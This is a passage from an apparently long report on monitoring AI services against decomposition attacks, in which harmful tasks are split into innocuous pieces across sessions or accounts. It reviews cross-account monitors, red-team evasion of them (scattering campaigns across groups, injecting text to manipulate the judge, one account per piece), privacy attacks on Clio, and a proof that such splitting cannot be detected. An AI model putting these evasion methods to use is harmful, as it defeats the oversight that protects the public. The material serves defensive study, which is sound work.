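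Separating the pieces also helps them get past the models themselves, as in DecompBench. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the pieces of two harmful projects in three ways. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the pieces came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new session. But separate sessions did not meaningfully raise the success rate against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

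### How weak signals add up to an alarm

Brown and colleagues' monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score the request.** A standard monitor reads the request and its context, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Turn it into a vector.** An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, $e_t$. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. **Find a group.** Every group of earlier requests has a centre $c_j$, which summarises the vectors in it. The monitor looks for the centre most similar to the new request:

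$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\, \langle e_t, c_j \rangle.$$

If even the best match is too weak, the request starts a new group. Otherwise it joins the group and shifts the centre slightly.

4. **Collect the evidence.** The group keeps its most suspicious excerpts, whichever users they came from, and drops duplicates.
5. **Call a judge if there is enough evidence.** A language model reads the new request together with the group's most suspicious excerpts, and allows or refuses the request.

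The monitor calls the judge in two situations. One is when the request looks suspicious by itself, though not enough for an outright refusal. The other is when the group has accumulated enough evidence. If $s_{(1)}, \ldots, s_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest scores in the group, the monitor requires

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)} > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad s_{(k)} > m,$$

where the developer sets the threshold $\theta$ and the minimum score $m$. Suppose that $k$ is 5, $\theta$ is 2 and $m$ is 0.3. Five requests from five accounts, each with a score of 0.45, add up to 2.25 and bring in the judge, although none of them would have attracted attention alone. The minimum score keeps one or two very suspicious requests from implicating a group of otherwise ordinary ones.

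The judge's instructions give more weight to hostile steps that recur across sessions than to repetition within one session. They also tell it not to refuse merely because people mention software weaknesses, hacking competitions or repairs.

### Why most users hardly wait

The monitor compares each new request only with the centre of each group of earlier conversations. Regrouping all conversations after every request would be far too slow, and even comparing the request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a large service. If a million conversations form 10,000 groups, each request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million.

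Reading several excerpts with a language model takes much longer, but the monitor rarely does it, so about 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor. If 1% of requests went to a judge that needed three seconds, the average delay would rise by 0.03 seconds, but each of those requests would wait three seconds. Security professionals would probably wait more often than other users because their work is more likely to look suspicious.

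### Campaigns caught and honest users interrupted

The team mixed the attacks into recordings of coding agents and web assistants at work. In the table, a campaign is one attack with all its conversations. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, even a late one.

| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations interrupted |
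|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ordinary monitor's 75% is hard to reconcile with its much weaker result in the first test, and Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two tests used different tasks, and a campaign also gives a monitor many chances. If the monitor had a 13% chance of stopping each of ten requests, it would stop at least one 75% of the time.

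Comparing accounts let the new monitor catch about 11 more campaigns in every 100 at the same false positive rate. It also detected campaigns earlier, after 25.4 harmful steps on a measure that reflects the slowest detections, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of that reduction comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign counts at its full length. Even 25 steps may be enough to do serious damage.

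The false alarms are a bigger problem. For every 272 attack conversations in the larger test, there were 27,200 honest ones, so a false positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongly interrupted conversations. Even if the monitor had flagged every attack conversation, most of the conversations it flagged would have been honest. To catch 85% of campaigns, it would interrupt about 1,170 honest conversations, compared with about 2,450 for an ordinary monitor.

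On a real service with 10,000 honest conversations for each attack conversation, a monitor that interrupted the same 1.47% of honest conversations would interrupt about 40,000 of them for every 272 attack conversations. The monitor would probably also catch fewer campaigns, since its advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew.

A rate of 1.47% is about three times Sun and colleagues' limit for unrelated requests. Most of the honest conversations in this test were unrelated to hacking, so the false positive rate for penetration testers may be considerably higher. The test's rules forbade competition exercises, and the judge's instructions include a warning that this policy can block legitimate defensive work.

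A company could send the flagged conversations to investigators instead of refusing the requests. This would spare honest users most of the interruptions, but the attack could continue until someone reviewed the evidence.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could inspect how the monitor worked, including the scores it gave their requests and the groups it put them in, which few real attackers could do.

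The tests led to two improvements. Originally, attackers could scatter one campaign over several neighbouring groups so that no group accumulated enough evidence. The monitor now links each request to a set of related groups. Ambiguous examples also used to stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the judge only the most suspicious excerpts.

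The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the team had not expected. People looking for a jailbreak tend to try variations of the same idea, and the monitor can group these even when they come from different accounts. This partly makes up for the TRACE models' weakness against repeated attempts.

Some testers tried to manipulate the judge through the text it read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions and missed it in the other 18%, so a judge that reads strangers' text gives attackers a new target. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

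### When honest users look coordinated

Honest people often send similar requests at the same time, such as when a class has the same homework or a company's employees use the same template. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies how much this limits a monitor that has only the text of the requests. It covers distillation campaigns, which collect a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy. These differ from decomposition attacks, but they present a monitor with a similar grouping problem.

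In the best results, on 17 weeks of real chat traffic that Khilar had set aside, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier weeks, monitors that judged accounts one at a time had caught almost none.

However, the monitor detected coordination on a topic, whatever the purpose. When Khilar simulated an honest group running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, an earlier version of the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation.

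A short calculation shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose that an honest group whose requests look exactly like the campaign's appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. A monitor that would catch the campaign with probability $P$ must also flag that group with probability $P$. If the company tolerates false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\pi P \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

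If such a group appears in one week in ten and the company allows false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

The successful tests were also fairly easy in one respect, because the campaign controlled 14 to 50% of the accounts being compared. When the campaign's share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms at the intended rate. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign with 50 accounts would control 0.05% of them.

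Brown and colleagues' judge may be better at telling a class of students from a misuse campaign, since it reads the excerpts, while Khilar's monitor relies on statistical patterns. But Brown and colleagues took their benign traffic from separate recordings of agents at work, which probably contained little of the coordination that Khilar describes. The false positive rates may therefore be higher than they report for a service whose customers include many schools and companies.

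Companies can also use evidence other than text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million answers from Claude. Some of the prompts looked harmless on their own, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic also used shared payment methods, coordinated timing and network addresses to connect accounts. Khilar's results support combining the two kinds of evidence, because the monitor could find 96 to 100% of a campaign's accounts when it started with 30% of them. However, this test used thresholds that a company could not set in practice.

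Distillation leaves an unusually large amount of evidence, on average more than 600 exchanges per account in Anthropic's figures. A decomposition attack may need only five answers. If the attacker also uses separate payment methods and network addresses, the company has much less evidence to link the accounts.

### Keeping a list of abilities instead of the text

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps less information about each user. Experts first list the components that an attack would need. After each session, a language model reads the answers and marks which of these components they supplied. The marks for session $j$ form a list $v_j$ of zeros and ones, and Magnet combines a user's lists so that a component stays marked once any session has supplied it:

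$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n.$$

Magnet flags the user when $V$ contains a large enough share of the components of any listed attack. If the robot project were on the list, one session could add a mark for batteries, another for motors and a third for sensors.

In a test with 336 cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. The published scores imply that about 95% of Magnet's flags were correct. Another monitor, which kept a user's 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0% but became less reliable when the researchers flooded the history with repeated material. Magnet was less affected because repeated material adds nothing to its list.

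A list of marks reveals less than stored conversations, though a mark for part of a weapon is still sensitive. Marks also never disappear, so an honest web developer may eventually collect marks for most of the components of a phishing site, including a login form and code that sends email. The harmless cases in the test came from general chat and failed attacks, so they do not show how often Magnet would flag such a developer.

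The design assumes that all the sessions belong to one user ID. If an attacker uses a different account for each component, every list contains only one mark. Magnet also catches an attack only if experts have listed its components in advance. Brown and colleagues' monitor avoids both restrictions, but it has to compare the content of different people's conversations.

### What Clio showed about privacy

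Brown and colleagues' monitor stores conversation excerpts for every group, along with their suspicion scores and session IDs. The judge then uses what several people wrote to decide whether to help one of them. Their paper doesn't discuss privacy, but a company can hardly tell an honest user why they were refused without revealing something about other people's conversations.

Anthropic's experience with its Clio system (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) shows that a company can analyse conversations in bulk and still protect users fairly well, at least when it is only looking for general patterns. A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and another model writes a description of each group. Analysts read these descriptions instead of the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

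Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of the summaries, and the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The group descriptions must also omit private details, and a final check removes any that still contain them. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the team found no private information in the groups that remained. Clio also recovered the topics of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy.

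Anthropic also uses Clio to find misuse, but with the minimum group size and the final check switched off. This is understandable, since a minimum group size could hide a network of six accounts. Authorised staff can also trace the results to individual accounts. We can therefore learn little from the privacy audit about the version used to catch attackers. On its help page, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio to study general patterns, but this promise does not cover safety investigations.

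In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. This is good evidence that comparing accounts can reveal misuse invisible in any one conversation. Clio is less suitable for stopping an attack in progress because it analyses conversations in batches. It also finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, so it could easily miss a rare but dangerous attack.

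Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's other classifiers for mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless programming questions related to security, as well as conversations about Dungeons & Dragons. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone, partly because of the risk of false positives.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that Clio can leak private information even when all its protections are on. They ran a copy of Clio on real chats mixed with artificial medical ones. Their attacker could add conversations to the collection and knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom. From the published group descriptions, the attacker recovered the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost always right when confident. The attack worked less often on large collections, but automatic privacy checks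 missed serious leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that three outside research groups had studied Claude conversations with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The groups received only aggregated results, and Imperial College London audited the data's privacy and could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations before the analysis. They did not attack the live service, where planting enough conversations may be impractical, but their results make it hard to rely on the filters alone.

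### What companies may keep

A company has to keep a record of earlier requests to connect them with others sent weeks later. Many business customers had negotiated agreements under which Anthropic kept no such record. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It deletes them afterwards unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. According to an Amazon announcement quoted on Hacker News, this lets Anthropic detect patterns of misuse "not visible from a single exchange".

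Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* objected that the requirement overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. A hospital or bank that had promised to limit where its data went would have to accept the change or use older models. Forrester also noted that Anthropic says it will not train new models on this data, will use it only for safety, and logs all human access.

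CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that the company had changed course after business customers complained, but the headline overstates the change. According to Anthropic's page on these models, the standard policies still apply, but the company is phasing in an alternative from autumn 2026. It will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, while automated safety monitoring continues. OpenAI has announced a system called Private Safety Processing, meant to monitor for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and answers.

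Consumers have less control. If an automated system flags a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. The company's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets it use chats flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. A false alarm can therefore affect an honest user long after the interrupted conversation.

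Letting business customers hold their own data reduces what Anthropic has to store, but it may make it harder to compare activity across customers. If an attacker uses accounts at three companies, a monitor confined to one company's cloud can read only the activity there. To connect the activity at all three, Anthropic would have to combine at least some scores, vectors or excerpts from each, and sharing any of these would take information out of the customer's control.

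## A proof of what monitoring cannot do when accounts cannot be linked

Suppose the robot builder opens three new accounts and uses one to ask about batteries, another to ask about motors and the third to ask about sensors. The accounts have different payment methods and network addresses. A monitor that compares accounts may find that the three questions would fit one project. The company still has to decide whether one person is collecting the answers or three people each asked one question.

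In a preprint from August 2026, Sun and colleagues prove that no rule can settle this from the requests alone. They also calculate how many honest users a company would have to turn away to stop the attacks.

### Three strangers or one attacker

The proof compares two cases. In the first, three strangers send the questions and each keeps their own answer. In the second, one attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers on a private computer. The requests have the same wording, order, timing and account details in both cases.

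Any monitor makes the same decisions in both worlds, given the same random numbers if it uses chance. The first request is the same, so the first decision is too. Each later request then arrives with the same history of requests and decisions, so the monitor's next decision also matches. If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker in the second world gets a complete plan, while nobody in the first world does. If it blocks one, it stops the attacker in the second world but turns away an innocent stranger in the first.

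This is true even of a monitor with unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of what each request provides. It is also true of anything the company calculates from the requests, such as a suspicion score, a summary or the model's internal activations. The search tool that Liao and colleagues built can find earlier questions that would serve the same aim, but it can't identify who received the answers. Reading the model's answers, as TurnGate does, would not help either, because the model gives the same answers in both worlds.

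Whether the answering model refuses also depends only on the requests, so no training method can make it refuse the attacker's battery question and answer the stranger's when everything the company receives is identical. Continual training would not help either, because a company that updated its model every night on the day's requests would train on the same requests in both worlds and end up with the same model.

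The proof assumes that an answer supplies its piece in full, so it does not cover training methods, such as safe completion, that teach a model to withhold detail from everyone.

The two-worlds argument doesn't establish how often each world occurs. If three unconnected people almost never asked for these things, blocking one of the requests would rarely hurt anyone. How much protection a company can reasonably provide therefore depends on how many honest people need the same pieces. Glukhov and colleagues had already shown that limiting what a set of answers reveals can also make them less useful to honest users. Sun and colleagues calculate this loss of usefulness when the company doesn't know who will combine the answers.

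### The cost of stopping a first attempt

In the first case, the attacker asks for each piece once and gives up after a refusal, and $c$ honest people also ask for a given piece. Nothing the company can observe makes any of these $c + 1$ requests more suspicious than the others. To block the attacker's request with probability $p$, the company must therefore block each honest request with the same probability, so it blocks $cp$ honest requests on average.

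A single missing piece is enough to stop an attack, so the company should block the piece that the fewest honest people need. For each harmful task $h$, let $d_h$ be the number of honest requests for that piece, and let $D$ be the sum of these numbers over all the tasks. If the company is willing to block $B$ matched benign requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

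$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Suppose there are ten harmful tasks, and 20 honest people ask for the least popular piece of each. Then $D = 200$. If the company accepts 50 wrongful blocks on average, it can block these ten pieces for everyone with probability one quarter and otherwise block nothing. This stops all the attacks a quarter of the time, so the attack success rate is $1 - 50/200$, or 75%. No rule can do better under these assumptions, so lowering the rate to 50% requires wrongly blocking 100 honest requests on average, and stopping every attack requires blocking all 200.

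The company has to make one random choice for all ten tasks. If it chose separately for each, each task would still succeed 75% of the time, but an attacker who needed only one of the ten to work would almost always succeed.

Stopping every attack in the researchers' dataset would mean refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 matched benign requests, or 17.5%, even if a company blocked only the pieces that required the fewest refusals. A company that refused only 1%, or about 114 requests, could not guarantee an attack success rate below about 94%. It could lower the average success rate by concentrating on the tasks that take the fewest refusals to stop. Refusing 2.23% of the requests would stop a quarter of the tasks, but attackers could then move to the others.

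The formula also assumes that each piece belongs to only one harmful task. When a piece is useful for several, blocking it stops all of them. In a test that merged pieces from different tasks so that 80% were shared, the cost of stopping every harmful task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse a piece of a harmful task with little harm to honest users if almost none of them need that piece. Sun and colleagues kept only tasks for which every piece had at least ten honest counterparts, so their data can't show how many harmful tasks include a piece that almost no honest user needs.

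### Why returning users help the company

Honest users are easier to protect when the company can recognise them. Suppose the monitor blocks the first request from each new account and allows the rest. A software team that sends 100 requests for the same kind of function through one new account loses one request, while an attacker who uses a new account for each piece of a task and doesn't retry gets nothing. But if the 100 honest requests come from 100 new accounts, the rule blocks all of them.

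Sun and colleagues compared these extremes using the same requests and attacks. A monitor could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of honest requests when all the honest requests for a piece came through one stable account, but it had to block 17.5% of them when every honest user arrived with a new account.

They also sampled groupings between the two extremes, assigning honest users at random to a limited number of groups. With a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, the attack success rate was about 80% in the median grouping. It ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th, so the behaviour of honest users can matter more than the quality of the monitor.

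This suggests that a service for long-standing business customers would be easier to defend than a free chatbot that many people try once. This defense would also be hard on newcomers, who would lose access because they had no history of good use. And a good history doesn't prove that the current user is honest. The OALABS intruder, for example, worked from a software developer's copy of Claude Code.

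### What changes when people ask again

Most people who get a refusal can ask again. To keep a piece from an attacker who will try up to $R$ times, the company must refuse it all $R$ times. Honest people who want the same piece also try again, so the company reaches its limit on wrongful blocks much faster.

Let $d$ be the share of honest requests that a full defence would block if nobody retried, and let the company switch this defence on with probability $x$. A share $dx$ of honest users then meets refusals on all $R$ attempts. Counting retries, the company blocks $Rdx$ requests for every $1 + (R-1)dx$ that honest users send, so the share of honest requests it blocks is

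$$\beta = \frac{Rdx}{1 + (R-1)dx}.$$

The attack success rate is $1 - x$. Solving for $x$ gives the lowest rate the company can guarantee:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,\{R - (R-1)\beta\}}\right).$$

With one attempt, this is the earlier formula again, with shares in place of numbers. The median grouping corresponds to $d = 0.0506$. If the company blocks at most 1% of honest requests, so that $\beta = 0.01$, the result is:

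| Attempts allowed per piece | Lowest attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% |
| 4 | 95.0% |
| 8 | 97.5% |
| 16 | 98.8% |

Returning users no longer help much either. In the best case for the company, where the 1% limit was enough to stop every first attempt, the rate rises to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

These figures treat every refusal as a separate harm. A company could instead measure the share of honest users who never get an answer, $f$. The limit then becomes $1 - f/d$, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. In the last row of the table, only 0.063% of honest users never get an answer. A company that accepted 1% could keep the attack success rate at about 80% even with sixteen attempts, but it would refuse about 14% of all honest requests.

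The second way of counting seems fairer to a company whose main concern is whether people eventually get help. Under it, four in five attacks still succeed. It also requires the company to refuse a piece every time anyone asks for it, however they phrase the request, and a language model that judges each request separately is unlikely to be that consistent.

### Testing ten policies

To find out how far practical defences fall short of these limits, the researchers built tasks that a computer could check. They started with 500 harmful programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox, and used nine to develop the method. Two commercial models refused all of the remaining 491 when asked directly. An open-weight model with its refusals removed then split each task into two to six pieces.

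For 262 tasks, that model could not write the program alone, the commercial service supplied every piece, and the assembled program worked. Language models created honest counterparts by rewriting the request for each piece to fit a legitimate setting. The researchers kept a counterpart only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's piece. The final set contained the 91 tasks with enough counterparts for each of their 365 pieces.

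The researchers kept the text and order of the requests fixed and changed only which request belonged to the attacker, so that a monitor could not exploit accidental differences between the honest and harmful versions. Over many rounds, each request was the attacker's about equally often.

One of the ten policies was to have no defence. Two others judged only the current request, one by looking for patterns of words and the other by using Granite Guardian, a ready-made safety classifier. Six kept some record of earlier requests, including TwinGate and adapted versions of the monitors by Chen and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. The last was an ideal policy that no company could build, because it received an exact list of which piece each request would supply.

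The researchers set the monitors' thresholds on separate tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table shows the results on 21 evaluation tasks, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
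| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Groups of similar requests, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of requests, adapted from Chen and colleagues | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge that also reads descriptions of possible harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Judge that reads only a neutral list of abilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
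| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each piece | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

The adapted version of Chen and colleagues' monitor did best among the policies that stayed within both limits, but it stopped only about one attack in forty. Repeated attempts weakened the defences further.

The ideal policy treats the whole service as one user and blocks any request that would complete a harmful set. It stopped every attack, but it also blocked about 22% of matched benign requests because it counted pieces that had gone to unrelated people. A policy with the same exact knowledge but a separate record for each account blocked no benign requests and stopped no attacks, since each of the attacker's accounts held only one piece.

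Some of the 22% comes from having to decide in real time. With all the requests known in advance, a company could have stopped every attack by blocking about 17% of the honest ones. A hypothetical defender who also knew which answers went to the same person could stop every attack without blocking any honest requests. Better language understanding therefore can't prevent most of the blocking of honest requests, because the defender would still not know which answers went to the same person.

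Five of the practical monitors' eight scoring methods ranked a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated request at least 96.9% of the time. But the policies that stayed within the limits and blocked anything at all blocked the attacker's requests about as often as matched benign ones.

The thresholds transferred badly to 23 further tasks from 11 families that the monitors had not encountered. The version of Chen and colleagues' monitor now let through only 2.5% of attacks, but it blocked 65% of matched benign requests. Even with each threshold chosen after the results were known, the best practical policy let through 96% of attacks when it could wrongly block only 1% of benign requests, and 60% when it could block 10%.

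These results are not a fair test of the original monitors. Every policy in this comparison that judged requests with a language model used the same two-billion-parameter model, and none could read the answers or tool results that some of the originals use. A stronger judge would probably recognise more of the pieces, but it could not make up for the missing information about who receives them.

### Why TwinGate did so much better in its own tests

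One of the tested defences, *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), was designed for this situation, in which a company receives a stream of anonymous requests with no reliable account details. TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers. The first comes from a network trained to give similar lists to requests that serve the same harmful aim, even if their subjects look different. The second comes from an ordinary network and keeps TwinGate from treating people as accomplices merely because they are interested in the same topic.

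In its own tests, which covered 3.62 million requests and about 8,700 harmful aims, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful aims with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Simulated attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time. Yet in the later comparison, TwinGate blocked nothing. Bowen Sun is the first author of both papers, so bias from a rival can't explain the difference.

Part of the reason is that TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens of each request in the comparison, while the requests were typically well over 1,000 tokens long. Much of what it read was introductory text that many requests shared. The researchers fixed this and let it read up to 512 tokens. It then had a 78% chance of ranking a request for one of the pieces above an unrelated one, but a 49.6% chance of ranking an original attack request above a matched benign one, which is no better than guessing. It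 still could not block anything within both limits, because it gave nearly all the requests almost the same score.

The choice of honest requests probably matters more. The TwinGate tests took harmful aims from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from general collections of instructions. The same models split both kinds into pieces, which should keep a monitor from telling them apart by style. But the harmless aims did not need the same pieces as the harmful ones. A monitor can get a very low false positive rate on such data by learning which subjects attackers ask about, and then wrongly flag an honest user who needs one of the same answers.

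TwinGate's result may therefore help most users but do little for people whose benign requests match the attackers'. Sun, Li and colleagues show that a company can find many distributed attacks from text alone when attackers ask about different subjects from everyone else. The proof applies when attackers and other users ask about the same subjects.

### How well the assumptions hold

The strongest assumption is that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from matched benign ones. The experiment can't test this, because the researchers built it in by assigning the attacker's role at random. They also compared the original attack requests with the rewritten honest ones. At first, several monitors could tell them apart almost perfectly, but only because every honest version began with the same 162 characters. Once that text was removed, those monitors did little better than chance.

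That is some evidence that careful rewording can hide a purpose, but models wrote both kinds of request. Real attackers are often more careless, as Talos's and Anthropic's records show, and a monitor can do much better against them than the formulas imply. The limit matters mainly when attackers are patient enough to imitate ordinary customers.

The tasks also favour the attacker. All were programming tasks with automatic tests, so the attacker knew whether each piece worked. In biology, it can take weeks in a laboratory to discover that an answer was wrong. Even without a defence, splitting never produced a working program for 229 of the 491 screened tasks. The 100% attack success rate in the table applies only to tasks for which splitting had already succeeded.

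Nobody knows how many honest people on a real service ask for each piece. The sparsest traffic the researchers tried had one matched benign request per attack request. In that traffic, the adapted version of Chen and colleagues' monitor reduced first-attempt success to 40% within the limits. Rare scientific questions may resemble this case, while common programming questions almost certainly have far more honest users per attacker.

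The share of honest requests blocked also depends heavily on which requests are counted. On the 11 new families, the ideal policy blocked about 25% of matched benign requests. In one simulated mix of traffic, these requests made up only 0.061% of the total, so the policy blocked less than 0.02% of all honest requests, a lower refusal rate than Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers.

Sun and colleagues prefer the higher figure because adding unrelated traffic makes the average look better without helping anyone the policy turns away. But a company may reasonably turn those people away if the harm is grave enough and the group is small, especially if it can offer them another way to get access.

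The proof also assumes that attackers can get new accounts that the company can't link to the old ones. New accounts are cheap on many online platforms. Passing a text-message check with a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification, the average was $4.93. These averages cover more than 500 social media and commercial platforms, so they are only a rough guide to AI services. Some AI accounts don't require the check. People no longer need to verify a phone number to use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, though developers must do so to get their first API key, which lets their software use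 the models.

Cheap accounts can sometimes be linked. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to particular companies, even though one reseller had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the campaign's traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In one case, Anthropic used technical details attached to the requests to trace them to individual researchers. But it could report only the accounts it had linked, and a decomposition attack can leave far less evidence than campaigns of that size.

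The work is also a preprint, so others still need to check it. The proofs are short enough for readers with some background in probability to follow, and the two-worlds argument doesn't depend on any experiment. The measured rates are less certain because they come from a few dozen tasks and one company's models, tested on a single day in July 2026. The researchers withhold most of the task collection because it could help attackers.

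### What could get around the limit

The proof covers defences that depend only on the requests and the account information that comes with them. A company can escape it by getting independent evidence of who receives the answers, or by restricting what a person can collect and combine. Sun and colleagues mention several possibilities:

- **Reliable identity.** If the company can tell that several accounts belong to one person, it can judge their requests together. The monitor by Isak and Dressman depends on this. Privacy-preserving credentials might let people show that they are not opening a second account without revealing their names.
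- **Reputation and payment.** A long record, or a payment method that is hard to replace, can connect requests and give the user something to lose.
- **Evidence of what happened later.** A trustworthy report from outside the service might show that several answers ended up in the same malicious program. If the work runs on the company's own machines, its logs may show someone putting the pieces together.
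- **Limits on new accounts and repeated attempts.** Charging for new identities or restricting how often people can ask makes it more expensive to collect the pieces. It helps most against attackers with little money or time.
- **Limits on use.** The company can restrict tools to systems the user has permission to work on, keep programs inside a sandbox, or release sensitive results only after a check. An access programme can combine such limits with a check on the user.

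These measures also burden honest people, who may have to identify themselves, pay more or wait. An identity check is much less useful if an attacker can steal a verified account or persuade several real people to ask on the attacker's behalf. In the second case, even a perfect record of who owns each account would not show that all the answers went to the same attacker.

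## Checking who gets access and what they may do

A company that can't tell an attacker's request from an honest one can look for evidence outside the conversation. One way is trusted access, in which the company gives fuller capabilities to users whose identity or purpose it has checked and a more restricted version to everyone else.

With such a programme, refusals turn away fewer legitimate users. In the earlier example, 10,000 legitimate users and one attacker need the same answer. If 8,000 of the legitimate users can pass a check to get the answer, the company can refuse everyone else and turn away only 2,000 legitimate users. The attacker then has to pass the check, take over an account that has passed it, or do without the answer.

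OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity, where honest and criminal users often need the same help.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later added tiers for people willing to prove they worked in defence. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

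Someone who uses GPT-5.6 Sol without special access is limited both by the model's training to refuse some requests and by separate filters that screen requests about cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue removes the filters for defensive work, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests.

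OpenAI compared these options on its own set of advanced requests, such as combining several weaknesses into one attack or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused. Safety training can evidently make a model refuse openly offensive requests very firmly. It is also less flexible than a filter. OpenAI can switch off a filter for one customer, but it had to train another model to let approved testers past the trained refusals. The published example is an open request for a tool that bypasses a security prompt, so the figures are little evidence of how Sol treats harmless-looking pieces of such a request.

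Individuals, companies and governments can apply. Companies describe their intended use and, according to OpenAI's application form, can expect a check of a government ID and some basic business information. Under the terms, only the company's own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised work. The company may not share its login details or sell the capabilities to others without OpenAI's written consent. It must also report any misuse it suspects.

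False information on the form counts as a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or take legal action. If a third party claims damages from OpenAI because someone used the approved accounts in breach of the terms, the customer has to pay. These terms give a real company a strong reason to watch its staff, but they are unlikely to worry a state-backed group using a false name.

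OpenAI continues to monitor approved users. Since September 2026, it has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. It concedes on the application form that its measures cannot prevent all misuse.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

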